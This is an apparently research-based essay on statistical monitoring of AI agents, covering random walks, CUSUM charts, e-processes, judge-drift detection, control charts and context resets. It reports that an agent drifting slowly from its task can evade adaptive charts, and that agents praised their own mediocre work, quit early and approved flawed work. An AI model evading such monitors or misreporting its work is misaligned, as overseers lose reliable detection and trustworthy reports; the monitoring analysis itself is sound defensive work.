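Khanal and colleagues tried to measure directly whether long tasks make results more variable. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, with three runs per task for each model in each of two kinds of agent software. Their variance amplification factor is the variance of the pass rate on long tasks divided by its variance on short tasks. They predicted values far above 1 for every model because they expected errors to accumulate. The measured values ranged from 0.26 to 2.60, and four of the ten models were below 1.

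This factor is based on variance across tasks, not across repeated runs of the same task, so it does not measure how far a single run may stray from the average. The factor is also close to what the pass rates alone would produce. A pass-or-fail result with pass rate p has variance p(1 − p), and the last column of the table shows this variance for long tasks divided by that for short tasks (own calculation).

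| Model | Pass rate, short and medium tasks | Pass rate, long and very long tasks | Measured factor | Factor from pass rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

A model that passes nearly all short tasks has little variance on them, so its factor rises as its pass rate on long tasks falls towards one half. A weak model that fails nearly all long tasks has little variance on those, so its factor is low. Khanal and colleagues recognise this pattern and call a high factor a sign of capability. But the factor would be the same whether each task gave the same result on every run or each run were a fresh toss of the same coin. In the second case, the variance of a pass rate from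 three runs would be a third of that in the first, for both short and long tasks, so the ratio would not change.

They also argue that success falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict, and cite two models as examples. Their rule counts a long task as four short ones, so the predicted pass rate on long tasks is the fourth power of the pass rate on short tasks. Of all ten models, eight have a higher pass rate on long tasks than the rule predicts. On medium tasks, which count as two short ones, six have a lower pass rate than predicted (own calculation). The data therefore do not show that success generally falls faster than independent errors would predict.

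Positive correlation of the kind the appendix assumes makes flawless runs more common, because it concentrates the errors in fewer runs, so it can't explain the faster decline that the appendix attributes to it. Suppose that half of all runs have a 2% error rate per step and the other half make no errors. The average rate is 1%, and 57% of runs get through 100 steps without an error, compared with 37% if every run had the 1% rate (own calculation). Flawless runs become rarer than the independent model predicts only if the risk of a first error rises as the task goes on.

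### Whether the risk of failure rises during a task

A run's hazard at a given point is its risk of failing there if it has not failed already. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, plots agents' success rates against the time a human needs for each task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves can't show that the hazard falls as a task goes on, though several analysts have used them to conclude that it does. Even if each task has a constant hazard, the average hazard falls because runs on hard tasks fail early, leaving the runs on easy ones.

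Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the hazard rises during the task. With a constant hazard λ, the probability that two independent runs of length t both succeed is e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−2λt), the same as for a single run of length 2t. The two probabilities remain equal when averaged over tasks with different constant hazards. If the hazard rises during a task, it is higher in the second half of the long run than in the first, so the chance that both short runs succeed is higher than the chance that the long one does.

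Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data. For the five frontier models in the older of two data releases, the results contradict a constant or falling average hazard. For the newer release, the results depend on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also cites an analysis of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Requiring four successes in a row cut this length by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4, less than the factor of four expected under a constant hazard.

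Errors that build on earlier errors would produce a rising hazard, but there are other explanations. If human time is a poor measure of difficulty and a model either can or cannot do each task, all its runs on a task have the same result, and the comparison suggests a rising hazard where there is none. Zhao concludes that separating these cases requires experiments with the same task at several lengths.

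An unbiased random walk with independent steps can also produce a rising hazard. Suppose each step adds +1 or −1 to a run's total error, and the run fails when the total reaches +10. Only 0.1% of runs fail in the first ten steps, because the walk needs time to get that far. Of the runs still going after 90 steps, 3.6% fail in the next ten (own calculation). A hazard that rises early in a task therefore does not prove that one error makes the next more likely.

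## Alarms on a running total

An alarm on a running total goes off when the total reaches a set limit, just as the walk at the end of the previous section failed when its total reached +10. An agent that never changes will still set it off eventually. Suppose the supervisor of the ±1 agent from the first section sets an alarm to go off when the agent is 100 units over or under plan. The agent stays unbiased, so every alarm is false. About 9% of runs have raised one by step 2,500, 63% by step 10,000 and 99% by step 40,000 (own calculation).

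### The chance of crossing a fixed limit

These figures follow from the reflection principle. Consider first only the limit at +100. When the walk reaches it, the rest of the run is as likely to go up as down, so for every path that ends above 100 there is a mirror-image path that ends equally far below. Half of the runs that ever reached +100 are therefore above it at the end. If Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x, the chance of having reached +100 by step T is

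2Q(100/√T).

With a second limit at −100, the chance would double to 4Q(100/√T), except that this counts runs that touched both limits twice. If a run touches +100 and then −100, reflecting the part after the first touch turns it into a run that reaches +300. The same argument corrects for runs that touch the limits three or more times, and the result is

4[Q(100/√T) − Q(300/√T) + Q(500/√T) − ...].

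By step 2,500, the chance that a run has triggered an alarm is 4 × 0.0228, or 9.1%. By step 10,000 it is 4 × (0.1587 − 0.0013), or 62.9%, although only 32% of runs are outside the limits at that step. The median wait for an alarm is about 7,600 steps (own calculation).

Correlated errors trigger the alarm sooner. If the correlation between neighbouring steps is 0.9 and fades as in the previous section, the variance of the total is 19 times as large as with independent errors, so 63% of runs raise an alarm within about 530 steps (own calculation).

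### Certain to happen, with an infinite average wait

A supervisor who worries only about overspending might drop the lower limit. An unbiased walk is still certain to reach +100, but the expected time to reach it becomes infinite.

Both facts follow from moving the lower limit further away. Žitković (2019), in *Random walks*, solves the classical gambler's ruin problem, and the solution implies that the walk reaches +100 before a lower limit of −b with probability b/(100 + b). The expected number of steps to reach either limit is 100b. With b = 900, the probability is 90% and the expected wait is 90,000 steps. With b = 9,900, they are 99% and 990,000 steps. As b grows, the probability approaches 1 and the expected wait grows without bound.

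Half of all runs cross +100 within about 22,000 steps, but about 8% have still not done so after a million (own calculation). These rare, very long waits make the average wait infinite. UC Davis' *First Passage of a One-Dimensional Random Walker* points out that every run in a simulation eventually crosses, but the average wait keeps rising as one adds more runs. An operator who wants to know how often such an alarm goes off should therefore use the median.

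A small bias changes the chance of reaching +100 or the average time it takes. If the agent underspends by 0.01 units per step on average, the running total has only about a 14% chance of ever reaching +100. If the agent overspends by 0.01, the total is certain to reach +100 and takes 10,000 steps on average (own calculation from Žitković's formulas).

### Why a limit that grows with √t also fails

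Even if the alarm limit grows with √t, as the spread of the walk does, the share of unchanged runs that have crossed it at least once keeps growing. At any one step, 5% of these runs are outside ±1.96√t, but they are not the same runs at every step.

Medical statisticians met this problem in clinical trials, where researchers want to look at the results before they have treated all the patients. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance of at least one false positive when two treatments are equally good and researchers repeat a 5%-level test at equal intervals.

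| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

A hundred independent tests would give at least one false positive in 99% of runs. The actual figure is lower because successive totals share most of their increments, so each test largely repeats the one before. A test rests mostly on new data only when the run has become several times longer. Each tenfold increase in the number of tests produces a false positive in roughly a quarter of the runs that had not yet had one, so about 65% of runs would have had one after 10,000 tests (own calculation).

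The figures assume normally distributed data. For outcomes with only two values, like the ±1 agent's, *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives a false-positive chance of 5.5% after 10 tests and 22.7% after 100. A single exact test usually has less than a 5% chance of a false positive because so few totals are possible, but the chance still accumulates with repeated tests.

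A larger multiple of √t only postpones the problem. By the law of the iterated logarithm, an unbiased walk keeps coming close to √(2t ln ln t), which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √t. The factor √(2 ln ln t) grows slowly, from 2.1 at step 10,000 to 2.6 at step one trillion.

If the number of tests is fixed in advance, a stricter threshold for each test is enough to control the overall false-alarm rate. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports McPherson's result that testing at the 1.07% level keeps this rate at 5% over ten tests. This means limits of about ±2.55√t instead of ±1.96√t (own calculation). McPherson also insisted that researchers specify the number and timing of the tests beforehand, but an agent that runs until someone switches it off has no such schedule.

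### CUSUM charts

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the general task of a monitor for deployed models, which is to compute a statistic from the data so far and raise an alarm when the statistic exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer detection delay (the time between a change and the alarm).

The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which goes back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page, makes this trade-off by forgetting old luck. It starts at C_0 = 0, and at each step

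C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + X_t − k).

The supervisor chooses the allowance k, usually half the systematic drift worth detecting, and an alarm sounds when C_t exceeds a threshold h. With k = 0.25, the increments −1, +1, +1, −1, +1 give C values of 0, 0.75, 1.5, 0.25 and 1. The initial underspend does not offset later overspending, because C cannot go below zero.

For an unchanged agent, the allowance makes C_t fall by k per step on average, so the chart keeps returning to zero instead of spreading. If the agent starts to overspend by more than k per step, C_t rises steadily. Treating the walk as continuous, the average time to a false alarm is

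(e^(2kh) − 2kh − 1)/(2k²),

and the average delay in detecting a drift of 2k that starts when the chart is at zero is

(e^(−2kh) + 2kh − 1)/(2k²).

To detect a drift of 0.1, a supervisor might choose k = 0.05 and h = 50. A false alarm then occurs after about 28,500 steps on average, and detection takes about 800. Raising h to 70 lengthens the average time to a false alarm to about 218,000 steps, but it also increases the detection delay to 1,200 steps (own calculation). To catch underspending as well, the supervisor needs a second chart with the signs reversed, which roughly doubles the frequency of false alarms.

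The fixed alarm at +100 is slower if the agent is under plan when it starts to overspend. An agent that is 80 units under plan and starts to overspend by 0.1 per step takes 1,800 steps on average to reach the limit, because it must first use up its earlier savings. The CUSUM chart doesn't count those savings, so it still takes about 800 steps or less to detect the change.

The Page–Hinkley chart is closely related to the CUSUM chart and is used when the normal level is unknown. In its common form, it subtracts the average of the readings so far and a small allowance from each new reading. It adds up the results and raises an alarm when the sum rises far enough above its lowest earlier value. A CUSUM chart can be written in the same way, with a known target in place of the average. The Page–Hinkley average includes readings taken after a change, so it gradually drifts toward the new level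 and the change becomes harder to detect. Adaptive baselines in general have this weakness.

A CUSUM chart makes false alarms rare, but an unchanged run that continues forever is certain to raise one eventually. With h = 50, about 30% of unchanged runs raise a false alarm within 10,000 steps (own calculation).

### Betting against the unchanged agent

An e-process provides such a ceiling. The idea is to bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each step multiplies it by

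1 + λX_t.

The bettor chooses the stake λ before seeing X_t, and for the ±1 agent λ must lie between −1 and 1. If the agent is unbiased, each factor has an expected value of 1, so the expected wealth stays at 1, and large wealth is therefore evidence of a change.

Ville's inequality gives the wealth at which to raise an alarm. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why for α = 5%, suppose that the bettor starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20. Stopping cannot make a fair game profitable, so the expected wealth is still at most 1. If more than 5% of runs reached 20, these runs alone would push it above 1. The bound holds no matter how often or how long anyone checks the wealth.

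As in the growth gamble, mean wealth is far from typical wealth. With λ = 0.1 and an unbiased agent, median wealth falls below 0.01 after 1,000 steps. If the agent overspends by 0.1 per step, the logarithm of wealth grows by 0.005 per step on average, and wealth reaches 20 after about 600 steps (own calculation).

The guarantee requires each increment to have an expected value of zero given everything that came before, but the increments need not be normally distributed or have constant variance. An agent whose expensive steps tend to follow each other violates this condition even if its average increment is zero. The bettor could then grow rich by raising the stake after each expensive step, even though the agent has not changed.

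### A boundary that holds at every step

The best stake depends on the size of the drift, which nobody knows in advance. One solution is to spread the initial wealth over many stakes and let each part grow separately. For σ = 1 and normal increments, a stake λ can use the factor exp(λX_t − λ²/2), which also has an expected value of 1, so its wealth after t steps is exp(λS_t − λ²t/2). (For ±1 increments the expected value is slightly below 1, so the guarantee still holds.) Averaging over stakes that follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/ρ gives a total wealth of

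√(ρ/(t + ρ)) · exp(S_t²/(2(t + ρ))).

Setting this equal to 1/α and solving for S_t gives the limits

±√((t + ρ) ln((t + ρ)/(ρα²))).

By Ville's inequality, the chance that an unbiased walk ever crosses the alarm boundaries is at most α (own derivation). The boundaries widen slightly faster than √t. This is necessary because an unbiased walk eventually crosses any fixed multiple of √t. The supervisor chooses the parameter ρ before the run starts. With α = 5%, the boundaries are tightest relative to √t at about step 8ρ.

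The table compares the three kinds of limit for σ = 1, α = 5% and ρ = 1,000 (own calculation).

| Step | Unchanged runs that have crossed ±100 | Limit of 1.96√t | Time-uniform boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | ±20 | ±82 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | ±62 | ±116 |
| 2,500 | 9% | ±98 | ±159 |
| 10,000 | 63% | ±196 | ±304 |
| 40,000 | 99% | ±392 | ±631 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | ±620 | ±1,035 |

At step 10,000, the time-uniform boundary is 55% wider than the limit for a single test. A supervisor who knows the run will end at that step can do better with a flat limit of ±224, which 5% of unchanged runs cross at some point (own calculation). A fixed limit is therefore a problem only if it is too tight for the length of the run or if the run has no set end.

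The boundary is also slow to react late in a run. With a drift of 0.1 from the start, the expected total crosses it after about 1,230 steps. If the drift begins at step 10,000, the expected total crosses about 3,550 steps later (own calculation). The CUSUM chart avoids this problem. In the betting picture with λ = 0.1, the logarithm of wealth changes by 0.1(X_t − 0.05) at each step. The CUSUM with k = 0.05 is therefore ten times the logarithm of the wealth of a bettor who gets a free top-up to 1 whenever wealth falls below 1. The top-ups prevent earlier losses from delaying the response to a late change, but they also make the game better than fair, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.

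### A test with changing judges

Companies often use one language model, the judge, to score the output of another. If the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has changed, perhaps because its provider updated it. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, distinguishes these cases with an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that humans have already scored. The current judge rescores one of these answers at regular intervals. A change in the product cannot affect the answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores shifts, the judge must have changed.

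Li bets on this gap with an e-process. Each of the five scoring criteria has two bets, one on a harsher judge and one on a more lenient one. To keep the overall false-alarm rate across all ten bets to at most 10%, an alarm is raised only when the wealth of at least one bet has grown 100-fold.

The tests used two datasets with human ratings, HelpSteer2 for answers by AI assistants and TL;DR for summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with an anchor after every fifth item and, in some streams, a change of judge at item 300. The original judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. One condition replaced it with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on most criteria. In another, the same model received a stricter scoring prompt, and in a third, Li lowered the scores by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each condition had 60 streams.

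Li compared the e-process with two other methods on the same anchor scores. One was a z-test on a rolling window, repeated at every new reading at the 5% level, which Li describes as the usual practice in industry. The other was a Page–Hinkley chart whose threshold Li had calibrated on 60 separate unchanged streams. The table gives detection rates, with the median delay, measured in items, in brackets.

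| Dataset and method | False alarms in unchanged streams | New judge model | Stricter prompt | Artificial shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, e-process | 3% | 97% (498) | 97% (370) | 97% (120) |
| HelpSteer2, rolling z-test | 75% | 73% (130) | 73% (138) | 73% (40) |
| HelpSteer2, Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% (555) | 65% (530) | 100% (295) |
| TL;DR, e-process | 3% | 83% (555) | 100% (205) | 100% (140) |
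| TL;DR, rolling z-test | 67% | 83% (168) | 83% (72) | 83% (50) |
| TL;DR, Page–Hinkley | 3% | 40% (550) | 100% (248) | 100% (165) |

Most of the z-test's apparently fast detections would probably have happened without the change. On HelpSteer2, it raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 streams and after it in the other 44, which is the 73% in the table. It also raised an alarm in 45 of 60 unchanged streams. If 16 of those alarms also came before item 300, then 29 of the remaining 44 streams would have had an alarm without any change (own calculation).

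The Page–Hinkley chart raised few false alarms, but it detected the new judge model on HelpSteer2 no more often than it raised false alarms. The chart's performance depends on its allowance, so another setting might detect small changes better. Its calibration holds only for streams of the same length, whereas the e-process needs neither calibration streams nor a fixed length. The 3% false-alarm rate comes from two of 60 streams, so the true rate could be from 0.4% to 11.5% (own calculation).

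The anchors also have to reveal a change in the judge quickly enough, because a harsher judge lowers the product's scores too, and the monitor on the product may raise its alarm first. Li therefore waits for a set number of items before blaming the product. On HelpSteer2 with the stricter prompt, the verdict was wrong in 29 of 120 runs with a wait of 50 items and in 10 of 120 with a wait of 300. With the artificial shift, only 50 anchors and one reading every 20 items, a wait of 50 items gave the wrong verdict in 48 of 60 runs.

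### Stopping agent runs that will fail

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to single runs of an agent. After each action, a verifier, usually another language model, estimates how likely the run is to succeed. E-valuator stops the run when these scores are bad enough. A false alarm here means stopping a run that would have succeeded, rather than raising an alarm about an agent that hasn't changed.

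The method computes how probable the scores so far are in failed runs and divides that by how probable they are in successful ones. In a run that will succeed, this ratio has an expected value of 1 at every step, like the bettor's wealth. If the two probabilities were known exactly, an alarm that stops a run when the ratio reaches 1/α would stop at most a fraction α of successful runs.

In practice, Sadhuka and colleagues have to estimate the ratio from past runs, and estimation errors can break the guarantee. They therefore set the threshold using a separate group of successful runs. They record the highest ratio in each run and choose a threshold that few of these maxima exceed, with a margin for the limited sample size. With their settings, this takes at least 116 successful runs for a false-alarm rate of 5% and at least 49 for a rate of 10% (own calculation from their formula).

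E-valuator was tested on six sets of mathematics and general questions, with two tool-using agents and with Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step, and it kept false alarms below the chosen rate on all six. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, it caught 78% of failing runs and stopped 31% of successful ones at an allowed false-alarm rate of 40%. Stopping runs whenever the verifier's score fell below 0.4 caught 84% of failing runs but also stopped 60% of successful ones. On the MATH dataset, E-valuator could save 16% of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

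A simpler method may do about as well as E-valuator. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) calibrated a single threshold on the verifier's score and compared it with two versions of E-valuator. On mathematics problems, the simple threshold was competitive at catching wrong answers and flagged them earlier, after about half of the solution. One version of E-valuator exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate at the 5% and 10% levels with one of the two models. Each method's delay was measured only on the failures it caught, so a method that also catches difficult cases late in a run will look slower.

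These runs are short and finite, so past runs show directly how extreme a successful run's scores get. The flat limit of ±224 has the same advantage over the time-uniform boundary. E-processes are more useful for an agent that runs indefinitely.

### The price of caution

No choice of method removes the basic limit on how soon a small drift becomes visible. Since systematic drift grows with T and chance only with √T, a drift of μ reaches z standard deviations when μT = zσ√T, which gives

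T = (zσ/μ)².

With μ = 0.01, σ = 1 and z = 3, the expected total reaches three standard deviations after 90,000 steps. At that point, the actual total is still below three standard deviations in half of all runs. The agent must run for about 183,000 steps to have a 90% chance of exceeding that threshold (own calculation).

The table gives the number of steps for three sizes of drift, all present from the start (own calculation). The second column is for a single test at a planned time. The third is for a bettor who happened to choose the best stake, and the fourth is for the boundary with ρ = 1,000. Both of these allow checks at every step, with a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

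| Drift per step | Three standard deviations | Best stake | Time-uniform boundary | Average overspend at three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 600 | 1,230 | 90 |
| 0.03 | 10,000 | 6,700 | 10,300 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 90,000 | 60,000 | 108,000 | 900 |

The best stake needs fewer steps than the single test because a 5% false-alarm rate is less strict than a threshold of three standard deviations. In every column, a drift one tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as many steps to detect.

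The last column is μT = z²σ²/μ, so a smaller drift adds up to a larger total before anyone can detect it. An agent that overspends by 0.1 per step is 90 units over plan when the drift becomes detectable, while one that overspends by 0.01 is 900 units over. Reducing σ helps more than a better test would. If a more accurate forecast halves the random variation per step, detection takes a quarter of the time and the overspend by then is a quarter as large.

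### Detecting a change and limiting the harm

An alarm can detect that the agent has changed or limit the harm it does, and each purpose requires monitoring a different quantity. To detect a change, the supervisor should monitor the increments, because they show the change directly, while the total also contains all the earlier luck. A CUSUM chart or an e-process uses the increments, with a threshold based on the false-alarm rate the supervisor can accept. When the alarm goes off, the supervisor should find out what is different. Xie lists recalibration, an audit, human review and suspending a feature among the possible responses.

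To limit harm, the total needs a hard limit even if nothing has changed, because a loss does the same damage whether it comes from a fault or from bad luck. The company should set this limit according to what it can afford to lose and enforce it in software, because losses can grow far beyond the limit while it waits for statistical evidence. With a drift of 0.01, the hard limit at +100 stops the agent after 10,000 steps on average, whereas the single test needs 90,000.

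Reaching the hard limit is only weak evidence of a fault. Within 10,000 steps, about 67% of agents with a drift of 0.01 reach +100, compared with 32% of unbiased agents (own calculation). If the supervisor treats each stop as proof of a fault, many healthy agents will be replaced or retrained unnecessarily. The opposite mistake is to raise the limit because the stopped agents usually turn out to be healthy.

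Planners can still use the random walk to calculate how often a hard limit will interrupt a healthy agent. For only 1% of unbiased runs to hit a limit of +100, runs can be no longer than about 1,500 steps. Runs of 10,000 steps would need a limit of 258 for the same 1% rate (own calculation). A company that cannot tolerate a total that high has to accept more interruptions, shorten the runs or reduce the variation per step.

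A hard limit does not save money on average if the agent is unbiased. By Wald's identity, which Žitković proves, the expected total at stopping is the average increment multiplied by the expected number of steps, if that number is finite. An unbiased agent's average increment is zero, so its expected total is zero with or without the limit. If runs stop at +100 or at step 10,000, whichever comes first, 32% end at +100 and the rest end about 46 units under plan on average (own calculation). The limit prevents the largest overspends, but it also stops runs that would have recovered.

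## Moving baselines and resets

The alarms in the previous section compare an agent with a plan or with human scores that stay the same. An agent that is supposed to learn has no such target, so its monitor has to take a baseline from the agent's own earlier behaviour. That baseline can stay fixed or be updated as the agent changes. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared the two on simulated groups of agents.

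### A control chart for agents that learn

A control chart plots one quantity over time between an upper and a lower limit. The limits come from a reference window of earlier readings:

mean of the window ± k × standard deviation of the window.

A reading outside the limits raises an alarm. With k = 3, a window of 200 readings and independent, normally distributed data, about 0.3% of readings raise a false alarm (calculated here from a formula in the paper).

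Each simulated group had five agents based on GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, and a pool of 50 questions. Ten of the questions had answers that changed from time to time, like a question about today's weather, and the rest had fixed answers. Each agent began with a different share of the answers. At every step it picked another agent, asked it five questions and could store the replies. Agents that kept the first answer they had stored were soon getting only about 20% of the changing questions right, which is no better than guessing. Agents that favoured recent answers did substantially better, so agents had to keep changing their stored answers to do the task well.

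To monitor a group, Helm and colleagues compared its answers at every pair of steps and condensed the differences into one number per step. Similar numbers at two steps mean that the group answered similarly at both. They drew two charts for a group that favoured recent answers. The fixed chart took its limits from steps 100 to 300 and kept them. The group's number gradually sank below the lower limit, which set off repeated false alarms. The adaptive chart recalculated its limits at every step from the latest 200 readings, and the number stayed mostly within them.

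This comparison is based on a single simulated group. Helm and colleagues also calculated the numbers for all steps together, so each number depends partly on later answers, which a live monitor would not have.

### What an adaptive chart misses

Helm and colleagues propose a trade-off between a fixed baseline, which flags legitimate learning, and an adaptive one, which can miss a change that is slow enough. They also found that an agent that deliberately departs from its task can avoid detection by an adaptive chart if it does so slowly.

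An adaptive chart provably reacts to a lasting jump only for a limited time. Once its window contains only data from after the jump, the chance of an alarm returns to the false-alarm rate. The same happens to a CUSUM chart if its target comes from a moving window. Under further assumptions, each type of chart provably fails at one of the two tasks. It is only a conjecture that no monitor of any kind can do both.

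The proofs assume that an unchanged system gives independent readings with a constant distribution. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption does not hold in their simulation. It also excludes the gradual learning that makes an adaptive chart necessary.

Alarms can stop long before the window has filled with readings from after a jump. Suppose the readings jump by a very large amount δ, and a share p of the window lies after the jump. The window's mean is then pδ and its standard deviation about δ√(p(1 − p)), while a new reading lies (1 − p)δ above the mean. That is more than three standard deviations only if p is below one tenth. With a window of 200, the alarms stop after about 20 readings, however large the jump (own calculation). The paper's appendix states that a large enough jump stays easier to detect for the entire window, but its argument does not account for the jump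 also widening the limits.

Slow changes are even harder to detect. If the level rises by 0.005 standard deviations per step, it rises by ten standard deviations over 2,000 steps. But the latest reading is on average only half a standard deviation above the mean of the last 200 readings, so about 0.5% of readings trigger an alarm, compared with 0.3% for an unchanged agent (own calculation).

### A random walk measured from a moving baseline

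The proofs do not cover an unbiased random walk, because its totals are not independent. But the effect of a moving baseline on a walk can be worked out directly. Let the baseline be the average of the last w totals. The gap between the current total and this baseline is

G_t = S_t − (S_{t−1} + S_{t−2} + ... + S_{t−w})/w.

Each difference S_t − S_{t−j} contains only the last j increments. Averaged over j from 1 to w, the latest increment has a weight of 1, the one before it (w − 1)/w, and so on down to 1/w. Older increments cancel. These are the same weights as in the time average of a walk of w steps, so the variance is the same too:

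Var(G_t) = σ²(w + 1)(2w + 1)/(6w),

or about σ²w/3. It does not contain t. With σ = 1 and w = 200, the gap has a standard deviation of 8.2 at every step from 200 onwards. The distance from the starting point still has a standard deviation of σ√t, which is 316 after 100,000 steps (own calculation).

A systematic drift of μ per step adds only μ(w + 1)/2 to the average gap. If an agent overspends by 0.01 units per step, the average gap is about 1 unit, which is too small to notice against a standard deviation of 8.2. After 100,000 steps, the agent is on average 1,000 units over plan, but the average gap is still about 1 unit (own calculation).

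A monitor with a moving baseline therefore needs a second, fixed reference. The moving baseline can detect sudden changes, while the fixed reference shows how far the agent has moved since the start. The limit on that distance should depend on how much change the operator can accept, because a limit based on the early scatter would flag ordinary learning. When the agent reaches the limit, a person should decide whether the change was wanted. If it was, the operator can set a new fixed reference, but should keep the old one on record so that a series of approved changes remains visible.

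A fixed reference works best for things that should not change. In the simulation, the 40 questions with permanent answers would suit this kind of test. Accuracy on them was nearly perfect whether or not the agents favoured recent answers, so a drop would have been a sign of a problem rather than learning. The test would miss errors that affect only the questions whose answers change.

### How a reset bounds the error itself

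A moving baseline changes what the monitor compares the agent with, while a reset returns the agent's error itself to a known value. Physicists have studied processes with random resets since Martin Evans and Satya Majumdar's *Diffusion with Stochastic Resetting* (2011). Godrèche and Luck (2022), in *Maximum and records of random walks with stochastic resetting*, use a discrete-time version. At each step, the error returns to zero with probability r and otherwise changes by a random increment as before.

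Let V be the variance once it has stopped changing. A reset leaves no error, and any other step adds σ², so

V = (1 − r)(V + σ²), which gives V = σ²(1 − r)/r.

With a reset probability of r = 0.01 per step and increments of standard deviation σ = 1, resets come every 100 steps on average. The long-run variance V is 99, because only the increments since the last reset count and at a random moment there have been 99 of them on average. The standard deviation is therefore about 10. *Stochastic resetting* (Gupta and Jayannavar, 2021) gives a formula for the continuous-time version, in which the variance reaches 63% of its final value after 100 steps and 99% after about 460.

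Resets make the time average converge again. *Autocorrelation functions and ergodicity in diffusion with stochastic resetting* (Stojkoski, Sandev and colleagues, 2021) shows that the correlation between two readings falls exponentially with the time between them, because any reset in that time makes them independent. The variance of the time average therefore shrinks to zero as the run gets longer, and the process is ergodic in the mean. For r = 0.01, the time average over 10,000 steps has a standard deviation of 1.4, compared with 58 without resets (own calculation).

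On a monitor's screen, a random walk with resets could look much like one with a moving baseline, because both plots show a quantity that stays near zero with a standard deviation of 8 to 10. But the agent is near its reference with resets, while with a moving baseline it may be hundreds of units away.

Even with resets, the error exceeds 30 units in either direction about 1.3% of the time. This is five times as often as under a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, because some gaps between resets are long. Godrèche and Luck show that the highest value reached so far keeps growing, but only logarithmically with time. For the ±1 agent, it averages about 36 units after 10,000 steps and 68 after a million. Half of all unbiased runs without resets set off the alarm at +100 within about 22,000 steps, but with resets this would take about 150 million steps on average (own calculation).

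Resets do not eliminate bias either. Stojkoski and colleagues find that with a systematic drift of μ per step and a reset rate of r, the average error settles at μ/r instead of zero. An agent that drifts by 0.1 per step and is reset about every 100 steps is therefore off by about 10 units on average.

### Fixed intervals and imperfect resets

An operator is more likely to schedule resets than to leave them to chance. Barkai, Flaquer-Galmés and Méndez (2023), in *Ergodic properties of Brownian motion under stochastic resetting*, show that equal intervals produce the smallest variance for a given average interval. In their formula, the long-run variance is proportional to ⟨τ²⟩/⟨τ⟩, where τ is the time between resets and the angle brackets denote averages. Long intervals count for more because they take up more of the run and give errors more time to accumulate.

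With a reset exactly every 100 steps, the variance averages about 50, half of what random resets give. But instead of settling, it rises from zero to about 100 and drops back at each reset, so the standard deviation is about 10 just before a reset. A check made right after a reset will always show little error, so the operator should measure the error just before the reset.

Irregular resets can fail to keep the error bounded. For ordinary diffusion, *General approach to stochastic resetting* (2022) finds that the spread levels off only if the intervals between resets have a finite mean and a finite variance. If a team reconciles an agent's records whenever it has time, most intervals may be short and a few extremely long, and the long ones will determine the typical error.

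A reset can also remove only part of the error. *Diffusion with Partial Resetting* (2022) covers this case for fixed intervals. If a fraction a of the error remains, each reset multiplies the variance by a². The variance just before a reset then approaches σ²n/(1 − a²), where n is the number of steps between resets. For n = 100 and σ = 1, resets that remove half the error keep the standard deviation below 11.6, and resets that remove a tenth keep it below 23 (own calculation). Reminders in a conversation may work like partial resets.

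If each reset sets the agent to a reference value with its own independent error, of variance s², the variance just before the next reset is σ²n + s². If the reference is wrong by the same amount every time, resets never remove that error. The worst case is a reference that comes from the agent's own last state, because each new reference then builds on the previous one and the errors form a random walk. If each reference adds an error with a standard deviation of 3 units, the accumulated error after 100 resets has a standard deviation of 30 units (own calculation).

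### What a reset of an agent restores

*Context engineering* (He, 2026) notes that an agent's growing context eventually reaches the token limit or costs money for text that no longer helps. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a context reset as a remedy in a 2026 engineering account. The software clears the context completely and starts a new agent, which receives a structured handoff with the state of the work and the next steps. Compaction instead lets the same agent continue with a summary of its history.

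Anthropic used context resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early when it seemed to be nearing its context limit, and compaction alone did not solve this. The resets did, but they made the system slower and more complex, and used more tokens. They also depend on the handoff containing enough information for the next agent to continue. With Claude Opus 4.5 the problem largely disappeared, and Anthropic dropped the resets. Both models now have successors, so developers would need to test whether a current model needs context resets.

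A fresh context leaves existing errors in the work. If the old agent wrote a bug and described the feature as finished, the new agent inherits both the bug and the description. Anthropic found that agents confidently praise their own mediocre work, so it had a separate agent test the running application. Before each stage, the two agents agreed on criteria for success, which served as a fixed reference. One stage had 27 criteria, and a stage failed if any grade fell below its threshold. The testing agent needed several rounds of adjustment because it initially found real problems and then talked itself into approving the work anyway.

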